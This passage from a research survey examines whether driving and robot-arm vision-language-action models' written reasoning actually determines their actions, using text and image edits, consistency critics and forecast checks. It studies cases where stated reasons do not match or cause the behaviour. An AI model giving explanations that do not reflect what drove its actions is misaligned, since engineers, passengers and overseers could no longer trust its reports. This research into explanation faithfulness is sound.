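AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, but changing the decision in its text had little effect on the path. A statement can match an action without causing it if both have the same cause. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with the images. If the instruction is to turn left, the network can use it both to write "turn left" and to plan the turn, and rewriting the sentence then leaves the turn unchanged. A passenger could still use the statement to predict which way the car will go.

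Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 46% of scenes, about as often as a coin toss would. Yet it responded more than any other model when text edits changed its stated decision. These results can both be true because reversing a decision can change the car's speed, or move its path slightly, without changing the side on which the path ends.

Road curvature could also affect the direction measure, which Manalu and colleagues do not discuss. They judged direction by the sideways position of the path's endpoint. A car that travels 40 m around a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 400 m ends about 2 m to the right of its original heading. If it also moves half a metre to the left within its lane, it still ends 1.5 m to the right, so the test would count a correct statement that it moved left as a contradiction. This would matter more for Alpamayo, whose sentences often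 describe small nudges, than for AutoVLA, whose 7 m separation suggests turns.

Curvature may not be the whole explanation. If the roads bend left as often as right, the bends should largely cancel out when we compare the typical endpoints of "left" and "right" scenes, and real nudges should still separate them. These endpoints were only 1 cm apart. But the average group had fewer than 80 scenes, and bends move the endpoint by several metres, so a difference of half a metre could easily disappear.

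A better measure would use the same scene twice, once with "nudge left" and once with "nudge right", and record which way the path shifts. Because the road is the same both times, its curvature doesn't affect the difference between the two paths. Manalu and colleagues made such edits, but they report only how far the path moved, not in which direction.

### Removing the cited object

For the image edits, Manalu and colleagues found the object that each model had cited and erased it from every frame and camera view where it appeared. They chose software that also removes shadows and reflections, because the red glow of an erased car's brake lights would reveal that the car had been there. Five people rated the edited images for realism and quality of removal, with an average score of 4.61 out of 5. After these steps, 157 objects remained for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

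The new text never mentioned the removed object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the models do not habitually invent the objects they mention. It does not show that the objects had caused the action, because any accurate description of the scene would also omit a truck that is no longer there.

The path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. The truck therefore probably did not determine the path, and neither sentence explains it.

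Manalu and colleagues judged these cases by inspection and do not report how often the path failed to change, so readers cannot tell how often the original explanation was false. To interpret such a count, they would also need to remove objects that the text had not cited and compare the results, since any edit to an image may change the path slightly.

Oh and Lee made this comparison, though with models that choose among three decisions instead of planning a path. In videos of the moments before a collision, they masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a random patch of background. People changed their decisions far more often when the cause was masked, but the models did not. Averaged over the 16 trained versions, masking the cause changed the decision in 43.8% of cases, compared with 43.5% for an irrelevant object and 43.8% for background.

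These rates suggest that the models were not using the object that mattered, but 44% is a suspiciously high share of decisions to change after masking a patch of background. If the models choose their answers partly at random, many decisions would change even if the same video were shown twice. The experiment did not include a repeat run without a mask to check for this. If about 44% of decisions also changed in that run, the experiment would show that the models are inconsistent, but little about which objects they use. A visible mask also looks out of place on a road, which is why Manalu and colleagues carefully filled in the background.

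### The dispute over Alpamayo-1.5

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which objects matter. They sorted the visible objects in 850 driving scenes into three groups. An *active* object, or decisive cue, is one whose absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A *dormant* object has no effect now, but a single physically possible change could give it one within half a second. A *distractor* is irrelevant. For a car driving through a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant and a parked car on the far side is a distractor.

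Thirteen models then answered 7,285 questions about these objects. The best, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%, while guessing would have scored 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5, which builds on a model from the same family, scored 36.9%. It got 46.4% of the questions about active objects right, but only 30.7% of those about dormant objects and 32.7% of those about distractors. A model that misjudges distractors this often could easily cite a parked car as its reason for slowing down.

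The correct answers are based on judgement, because nobody can remove a pedestrian from a recorded drive and see what the driver would have done. A language model proposed the labels, and people corrected them in 46% of the scenes. Two people who labelled 50 scenes independently agreed well on active objects and distractors but less well on dormant objects.

The questions test knowledge of traffic, not what determined a model's planned path, so a high score would not mean that the model's explanations are faithful. Across the 13 models, scores on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of planned paths (r = −0.1).

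Chembu and colleagues also edited the reasoning text, and their result appears to contradict that of Manalu and colleagues. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five alternatives, which called for caution, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The model planned the same path every time, even when they hid the images and the car's recent movements, which left the text as the main source of information about the scene. They conclude that the model's path generator never uses the reasoning.

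That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. It rests on a single scene, and the researchers judged the effect by looking at plotted paths. Manalu and colleagues measured an average shift of 0.64 m across 349 driving events. That average is compatible with many scenes in which the path does not move, and the single scene may have been one of them. A shift of that size could also be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

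The scenes also came from different datasets. Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo on recordings in its native input format, while Chembu and colleagues used nuScenes, which has a different camera arrangement and only two labelled frames a second. Unfamiliar input might make a network rely more or less on its text, but it is hard to say which.

Another possibility is that the injected text never reached the path generator. With the images hidden, the generator had almost no other input, yet the path stayed the same under every text. Manalu and colleagues reinserted each model's own text through the same route as the edited versions, which at least allows a fair comparison between the edits and the paraphrase. The most useful check for Chembu and colleagues' test would be an edit already known to change the path.

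Some of their other results also suggest that text can affect Alpamayo's path. When they added a hypothetical change to the prompt, such as the light turning red, they flagged only 34% of its 1,000 paths as essentially unchanged, though the path moved in the right direction in just 16.8% of cases. This evidence is indirect because the text came from the prompt, not from the model's own reasoning.

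Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. In one of their examples, Alpamayo-1.5 approached a left turn with a yellow arrow, but its reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight. When they replaced the reasoning with a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the model planned to slow towards a stop. The average distance between the recorded drive and the closest of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

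They also built software, called TRUST, that estimates whether a partly written sentence will turn out correct and, if it probably won't, steers the choice of the next word. TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning traces, as judged by another AI model, from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 888 simulated drives, the car's greatest distance from the recorded path fell by a statistically significant 5.9%. The network and the starting scenes were the same with and without TRUST, so the difference came from the text.

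The safety benefit is less certain. In 300 difficult drives, collisions fell from 46 to 32, but Karnik and colleagues had chosen these drives because the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path, so some would probably have gone better on any second attempt. Luck may not explain the whole reduction, because a rival method that wrote four traces and used the best one also reduced path errors in these drives but still had 46 collisions. Over all 888 drives, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

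Overall, the evidence favours Manalu and colleagues. Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its path, but often only slightly, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether it affected a particular action.

### Robot arms

Karnik and colleagues repeated their tests on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It receives images from two cameras, writes a reasoning trace, and then produces the next ten movements of the arm and gripper. Steering made its text more accurate. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the arm completed 78.3% of 1,509 tasks with steering and 78.9% without it. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

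To find out why, they ran the same 100 tasks but replaced the model's text with other texts. Some edits inverted one type of claim, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and left the rest of the trace unchanged.

| Text given to the model | Tasks completed | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | 0% |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Action inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
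| Grasp state inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Objects swapped | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in completed tasks was statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points, but a robot that followed "release" whenever it should grasp would have shown a much larger drop. The inverted action text changed the gripper's commands less often than gibberish did. It also had less effect on how close the arm came to its target, though both effects were under a millimetre.

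Changing the text affected the commands, but the effects had no clear relation to the text's meaning. The sentence about which action to take should affect the gripper most, but inverting it had about as much effect as deleting the whole trace.

The percentages in the last column are hard to interpret without a paraphrase control. Gibberish can't serve as one because it removes the meaning as well as changing the words. The arm also keeps moving after each edit, so an edit that shifts it by a centimetre early on slightly changes the later camera images, which may change later commands. Running each edit from the same starting position, for only one set of ten movements, would separate the direct effect of the text from this drift.

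Karnik and colleagues also compared unedited text with the gripper's movements. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the other way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%. The cases with little movement may not all be mismatches, since "grasp the pot" could describe the goal while the arm is still on its way there. Movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain this way. After a stated intention to release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

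*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, which Karnik and colleagues cite, found that corrupting DeepThinkVLA's references to objects affected its success, but corrupting spatial terms or the order of steps did not. In Karnik and colleagues' own test, swapping objects in the text changed success by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to +7, so a modest effect is still possible. Differences in the tasks and in how the text was corrupted may also explain why the results differ.

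Timing is a further problem for robots that reason in text. In *embodied chain-of-thought* (ECoT), a model writes out the task, a plan, the current step and the positions of objects before each movement. This took about five seconds per movement in tests reported in *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's faster version generates the parts of the text in parallel, using text from the previous step as context. Its quickest form cuts the delay to 0.69 seconds by issuing each movement without waiting for the new text.

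In that version, the newest text cannot explain the movement that accompanies it, because the movement used an older copy. Using an older copy makes little difference to the plan, since only 8.4% of the plan's text changed from one step to the next in the recordings Duan and colleagues analysed. It matters more for an object's position or the next small movement. A faithful log must include the copy the robot used and when the robot wrote it.

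Old text did not obviously harm overall performance. The quickest version completed 77.5% of simulated tasks, compared with 70.3% for the original. On tasks that depended on the layout of objects, the quickest version completed 75%, compared with 83% for the version that waited for its text. Duan and colleagues suggest that outdated positions caused this difference, but with 100 trials each, it could also be chance.

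They report that the reasoning was comparable to the original's in faithfulness, or better. One way to test faithfulness in any such robot is to stop the text early and ask for the movement immediately. If the command after only the task and the plan is the same as the command after the full text, the later sentences about object positions did not contribute to it. Like deletion, this test can show that a sentence was unnecessary, but not that changing the sentence would have had no effect.

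### Unfamiliar inputs and redundant reasons

Edited inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data, where text and images usually agree. If a sentence describes a clear road but the image shows a blocked one, the model's response may reveal little about how it works when the two agree. AutoVLA's reaction to missing text could be an example, because a network that has always received text before planning a path may plan badly without it.

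Alpamayo-R1's results also fit this objection. Its path moved by 15% of the camera effect when a language model reversed the model's stated decision, but by only 3% when a template negated it. If the path depended only on the decision, these two edits should have had similar effects. A decision the model had written for another scene moved the path by just 2%, so the template's stiff wording may not explain the difference. However, that decision may have mentioned objects that weren't in the current scene. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing edits to which the model assigns high probability given the scene. Puthumanaillam and colleagues instead included contradictory traces in training, which makes such traces familiar but also changes the model being tested.

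A lack of effect can also mean that the reason was redundant, like either of the two equal speed limits in the hospital corridor. Text and images can overlap in the same way. In Chembu and colleagues' scene, rewriting the reasoning of another driving model, OpenREAD, did not affect its path while the model had images of the road. When they hid the images, the path began to follow the text, most clearly when they also hid the car's recent movements. OpenREAD can evidently use its text, but the images made the text redundant.

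Testing for redundancy requires changing the text and the images separately. A car that moves over for a stopped truck might be designed to use only the images, to use only the text, or to move over if either indicates a truck.

| Truck in the images | Truck in the text | Uses images only | Uses text only | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Moves over | Moves over | Moves over |
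| Yes | No | Moves over | Stays | Moves over |
| No | Yes | Stays | Moves over | Moves over |
| No | No | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Deleting the truck only from the text cannot distinguish a car that ignores the text from one that treats it as a second source. Manalu and colleagues removed the truck from the images and let the model write new text, which corresponds to moving from the top row to the bottom row, where all three designs behave identically. The third row is the informative case because the truck is removed from the images but remains in the text. Manalu and colleagues had the tools to test this case, since they could already erase objects and insert text.

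Redundancy between text and images does not explain every null result. DeepThinkVLA kept completing its tasks when its text specified the opposite action, so the text was not redundant with the images. If the text had a real influence on the actions, it should have caused at least some failures when it was wrong.

All these experiments edited text or images. None switched off a rule that the model had cited, so they don't directly test an explanation such as "my distance rule caps my speed". For a controller that solves an optimisation problem, the removal test does switch off the cited rule. This would also be easy in Ravichandran and colleagues' system, where an engineer could delete the rule about the wet-floor sign, leave the sign in view and see whether the robot drives across the floor.

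With a VLA, an engineer could put a rule such as "stay at least 1.5 m from people" in the instructions and run the same scene with and without it. A reworded version of the rule would be the paraphrase control. If the robot keeps the same distance in every run, the rule was not decisive, even if the robot cites it each time. The robot might have learned to keep that distance from its training videos. In that case, if an operator relaxed the rule to let the robot through a narrow corridor, it would still not move.

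## Consistency scoring: checking explanations against the scene, the action and the result

Consistency scoring uses only what the robot has already produced, so it does not require access to the model or a new run for every edit, as intervention experiments do. A person or a program checks whether the camera image, the written explanation and the action agree. If the explanation includes a forecast, they can also compare it with what happened next. The score measures whether the parts of a record fit together, unlike Temel's completeness scores, which measured whether each part existed.

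A clear mismatch is often enough to reject an explanation without an experiment, as when a car's explanation is that it is slowing for a cyclist but its planned speed rises. A match is weaker evidence, because an action can agree with an explanation without depending much on it. AutoVLA's path, for example, usually agreed with its stated direction but hardly depended on it.

### The chain from image to path

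Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied a driving model that writes its reasoning in a fixed order. From the camera image o, it writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for what it is about to do (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃), such as "yield" with "lane keeping". It then outputs a path a, made up of 24 points over six seconds. In an ideally faithful model, each item would depend only on the one before it:

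> p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

A model is *mechanistically faithful* if interventions confirm this structure. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the image must not influence the path in any other way that would keep the car in its lane. *Behavioural faithfulness* is a weaker property, which researchers can assess by checking whether the items agree in recorded outputs.

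The mechanistic definition is probably too strict for any usable planner of this kind. The manoeuvre vocabulary has seven options for speed and eleven for steering, or 77 combinations. On a bend, "lane keeping" doesn't specify how sharply the road curves, so a planner that received only the label would soon steer off the road. The planner has to take some details of the path directly from the image, even if the text determines the manoeuvre.

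For the behavioural version, Foutter and colleagues check five links:

> F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

Each R is 1 if the two items agree and 0 if they don't, so a single mismatch makes F zero. The last link compares the justification directly with the path, because a manoeuvre label can be too broad to reveal a contradiction. A path that speeds up into a bend might fit the label "speed adapt" but contradict a justification about slowing down for the bend.

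Foutter and colleagues argue that passing all five checks is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. They reason that if each item really produces the next, each must get its information from the one before, so neighbouring items will agree. Agreement doesn't show that each item produced the next, however, because a planner could compute its path from the image alone and separately write a description that matches.

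The argument that consistency is necessary assumes that when one item produces the next, the two also agree in their ordinary meaning, which is not always true. Suppose a model reports a child on a road that is actually empty, and the car brakes because of that report. The trace gives the real cause of the braking, but it fails when its scene description is checked against the image. The same happens when the hospital robot reports an obstacle after a false reading from the polished floor. A consistency check can therefore reject a faithful explanation of a mistake, which is the kind of explanation an engineer most needs.

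### Pinocchio, a critic trained on Gemini's labels

Foutter and colleagues first used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even where an annotator judged its text equal or worse. They concluded that training on path error does not reliably improve the reasoning, and built a critic, Pinocchio, to reward consistency directly.

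The researchers collected 40,000 reasoning traces. Google's Gemini model wrote a quarter of them for recorded drives, and the planner itself produced another quarter. The researchers introduced errors into the other half, either by swapping in part of another trace or by having Gemini rewrite one part so that it no longer fitted. Gemini then labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent, and they trained a smaller vision-language model to reproduce the labels. Four people also labelled 100 of the traces.

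| Link | Example of a failure | Gemini's agreement with the human majority | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The description includes a cyclist who isn't there | 87% | 0.81 |
| Scene description and justification | The car yields to a truck missing from the description | 87% | 0.78 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification is for stopping, the manoeuvre is "pass" | 95% | 0.94 |
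| Manoeuvre and path | The manoeuvre is "turn left", the path is straight | 88% | 0.88 |
| Justification and path | The justification is about braking, the speed rises | 88% | 0.90 |

Pinocchio's overall balanced accuracy was 0.87. This is the average of the share of consistent links and the share of inconsistent links that it classified correctly.

The agreement figures exclude the traces on which the four people split evenly (5 to 10 per link), which were presumably the hardest. Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If two raters each marked 85% of traces as consistent at random, they would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between Gemini and the human majority ranged from 0.52 for the link between scene and justification to 0.83 for the link between justification and manoeuvre.

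The printed instructions for Gemini do not quite match the five links. For the link between scene and justification, Gemini has to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. A description of a traffic light followed by a justification about a pedestrian would pass if the image showed both, although the justification doesn't follow from the description.

The instructions also count a vague justification as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about movement, so "Proceed with care" would pass for almost any path. Training on such labels could reward a planner for making fewer specific claims, and Foutter and colleagues do not report whether its justifications became vaguer.

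During training, the planner's reward was the sum of the negative path error in metres, the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities, and a term for correct formatting. If Pinocchio assigns every link a 90% chance of being consistent, the logarithms add up to −0.53. If one link drops to 5%, they add up to −3.42, which lowers the reward by as much as an extra 2.9 m of average path error would.

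### What the training changed

The planner was trained on drives in the United States, and Foutter and colleagues tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the car took.

| Reward used in training | Path error | All five links consistent | Image and scene | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
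| Path error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Path more probable with its own text than with text for another manoeuvre | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Similarity to the reference reasoning and path | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Path error and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio more than doubled the starting model's share of fully consistent traces, and its path error was less than 4% higher than with training on path error alone. It beat that training by 18 points on consistency, but 14 of those points could be gained without a specialised critic, by using an off-the-shelf model to compare the planner's output with the reference for the same scene. Pinocchio was better than this approach at matching text to path but worse at matching text to the scene. Its scene descriptions still failed in nearly a third of cases, which is a serious weakness if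 an explanation is supposed to name a sensory cue.

Gemini's several roles in the experiment make the gains harder to interpret. It wrote the reference reasoning after seeing the path the car would take, and labelled the training examples for Pinocchio, the critic used to train the planner. It also scored the final results. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect closer agreement with Gemini's judgments, including its mistakes. The human check doesn't rule this out, because its 100 traces came from Pinocchio's dataset, not from the trained planner, which could have learned to produce reasoning that Gemini wrongly accepts.

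A second judge would help. Chembu and colleagues graded driving explanations by averaging the scores of two models from different companies, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.97. The scores are therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one company's model, but both judges could still share a bias. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested language-model judges on step-by-step reasoning with errors planted at known places. The judges were much worse at locating an error than at detecting that there was one, and they consistently overrated reasoning with missing steps. A short robot explanation leaves out most steps on purpose, so human graders would be a safer check on Pinocchio's results than another model alone.

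The reward in the third row of the table favours a path that becomes less probable when someone replaces the reasoning with reasoning for another manoeuvre. This is close to rewarding dependence on the text, yet consistency stayed almost the same as after training on path error. Training can evidently affect agreement and dependence differently. Foutter and colleagues did not edit the Pinocchio-trained planner's text to test whether the path depended on that text.

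Foutter and colleagues tested the new planner by using Gemini to insert a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, into 66 German scenes and comparing the planner's output before and after. In 7.6% of scenes, the planner's text and path both responded and were consistent with each other and the hazard, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three. In the best case for the new planner, it succeeded wherever Alpamayo did and in two more scenes. If the planners were equally good, both of those scenes would favor the new one about a quarter of the time.

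The separate scores are more informative. The path was appropriate to the hazard in 21 scenes, but the text correctly identified the hazard and gave a suitable response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car responded to something its text had missed or described badly. A few of these cases may be random variation between two runs. The rest suggest that the path used information directly from the image, even after training for consistency.

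### Using consistency to choose the action

A developer can also check consistency while the robot is running. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines monitors that compare a car's text with its planned path before the car follows it. The comparison is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a van on the left, while the path is a list of coordinates. A monitor has to connect the two before it can judge whether the car would yield to the van.

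*Drive the Thoughts* also describes an earlier method for robots working at a table. The robot samples several sequences of actions, predicts their outcomes in simulation, and carries out one whose outcome matches its written plan. Changing the plan can therefore change which sequence the robot selects. An engineer could confirm this by changing the plan while keeping the same candidates. If the candidates are all alike, though, the plan will have little effect on what the robot does.

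Rewarding agreement during training does not guarantee it. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), Alpamayo-R1's training rewarded consistency between reasoning and action. Yet in the test by Manalu and colleagues, the model's stated direction matched its path in only about half of the scenes, although curved roads may explain some of the mismatches.

### Checking each cue against the image

A single verdict on a whole scene description can hide which part is wrong. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, score each claim separately. Their software splits a reasoning step into claims about objects, actions and positions, finds the relevant video frames, and runs detection and tracking programs on them. The score for a step is

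> g = number of claims verified / number of claims made

and the *Step Grounding Rate* is the average over all steps. If the hospital robot writes "A person is ahead, a wet-floor sign is on the left and the door is open", and the door is shut, the step scores 2/3. The software's labels agreed with human labels on 86% of 120 steps.

GPT-4o, the best of the eight models, scored 71.8% on questions about short videos, compared with 91.4% for human experts on a small sample. None of the eight is recent, so newer models may do better. Across the benchmarks, which included navigation and household tasks, grounding fell from 71.2% in the first quarter of a task to 52.8% in the last, so explanations given late in a long task may need more checking than early ones.

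Rahman and colleagues report that models with better grounding keep more of their performance in unfamiliar settings (r = 0.83), and call this a "behavioral law". The 24 data points behind this correlation come from only eight models, each tested on three benchmarks. They also argue that grounding is a separate ability from accuracy, because the correlation remains after adjusting for accuracy. However, ranking the eight models by accuracy or by grounding gives the same order on all three benchmarks, and the published accuracy and grounding scores on the video questions have a correlation of 0.99. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether grounding makes a model robust or better models are better at both.

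For robot explanations, the score checks the cues cited but not the reasoning. The software could not verify 14.2% of steps and left them out. The largest group of these were abstract claims such as "So I should wait", which contain nothing an object detector could find. The score also doesn't check whether a visible object is relevant. If a car slows for a red light while passing a parked van and its explanation cites the van as the reason, the mention of the van still gets the full grounding score.

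Some newer models show which part of the image each claim refers to. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), a model adds points or boxes to its reasoning, and training rewards it for marking the correct objects. *GroundingVLN* (2026) extends the idea to robot navigation and tracks the marked objects over time. A box would let the hospital robot's operator see at once that "obstacle 0.7 m ahead" refers to a patch of sunlight. The box shows what the text refers to, but the policy may have reacted to something outside it.

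### Comparing a forecast with what happened

The predicted outcome is the only part of an explanation that can later be checked against what happens. World-action models make this check possible for robots with learned policies because they forecast future images as well as choosing actions. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models in simulation. Cosmos-Policy generates the forecast and the action together, while LingBot-VA forecasts the images first and then infers the action that would produce them.

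After the robot has acted, Ruan and colleagues compare the forecast ô with the real observation o:

> c = exp(−α · d(o, ô))

Here d is the mean squared difference between compressed versions of the two images, and α is 0.1. A perfect forecast scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as d grows.

Successful attempts tended to have higher scores than failed ones. A simple classifier that used only this score reached an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. These figures overstate how well the score predicts success because they include only tasks in which successes had the higher average score.

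In the remaining tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts could score higher than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues call the cause *background collapse*. A robot that has stalled in front of the tap correctly predicts that the scene won't change, so it scores well even though it has failed. The score should therefore be read alongside a measure of how much the scene changed, because otherwise a stalled robot will seem to understand its situation well.

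The robot also used agreement between forecasts to choose actions. It generated eight candidates, averaged their forecasts and chose the one whose forecast was closest to the average. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. These gains are about 8 more successes in 1,200 attempts and 14 more in 500, so both could be due to chance.

None of these scores shows whether the robot acted because of its forecast. Suppose a person is blocking the hospital corridor. The direct route takes 5 s once the person moves and a detour takes 12 s, so waiting is faster if they move within 7 s. Two robots both forecast that the person will move in time, and both wait. One follows a fixed rule to always wait, while the other compares the two times and takes the faster route.

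| | Robot with a fixed rule | Robot that compares times |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of when the person will move | 4 s | 10 s |
| When the person moves | 4 s | 3 s |
| Action | Waits | Takes the detour |
| Action if the forecast is changed | Still waits at 20 s | Waits at 3 s |
| Score, using the squared error in seconds for d | 1.00 | 0.007 |

The first robot's forecast was perfect but had no influence on its action, so "I waited because I expected you to move within 4 seconds" would be an unfaithful explanation. The second robot's forecast was badly wrong but did influence its action, so "I took the detour because I expected you to be there for 10 seconds" is faithful, and an engineer can use it to find what to repair. A consistency score ranks the unfaithful explanation above the faithful one.

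Real models can resemble either robot. In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026), researchers erased information about the future from the internal signals that a video model passed to the part choosing the action. This changed the action about as little as erasing random information did, so the forecast had gone largely unused. By contrast, *Utility-WAM* (2026) reports that forecasts do change actions in several kinds of world-action model, sometimes for the worse. Its remedy includes skipping the forecast when it is unlikely to help. *Bind-WAM* (2026) describes Fast-WAM, which learns from video but makes no forecast once deployed. Any sentence about what such a robot expected would have to be invented afterwards, so a log should record whether a forecast existed when the robot acted.

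A model may also make a useful forecast and then fail to use it when choosing an action. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) measured how well different parts of a model ranked candidate actions by their outcomes. A simple readout of the forecast had a correlation of 0.19 with the outcomes, while the component meant to estimate each candidate's value had a correlation of 0.01. The value estimate had lost nearly all of the little information the forecast contained about which action was better.

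*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) checks whether a robot's forecast agrees with its action by inferring the robot's movement from the forecast video and comparing it with the action the robot proposes. This doesn't test whether the forecast matches the scene, so a robot that forecasts its hand closing around a cup, and moves to do so, passes even if the cup is somewhere else.

The forecast for the action the robot took is easy to check against the result, because the cameras record what follows. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) makes this comparison after each action to correct later forecasts, and reduced forecast error by up to 76.4%. For an explanation, the log would need to keep the original forecast, since that is the one the robot had when it acted.

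Forecasts about the foil are much harder to check. If the hospital robot stops because it predicted a collision at full speed, the stop prevents anyone from seeing whether the prediction was right. An engineer can run the alternative in a simulator, but learned simulators tend to be optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that standard learned simulators showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had really failed. A line fitted to the results gives a predicted success rate of about 18% when the true rate is 10%. An improved version cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A simulator as optimistic about collisions as the standard ones were about grasps would show the robot passing the visitor safely, making a justified stop look like a mistake.
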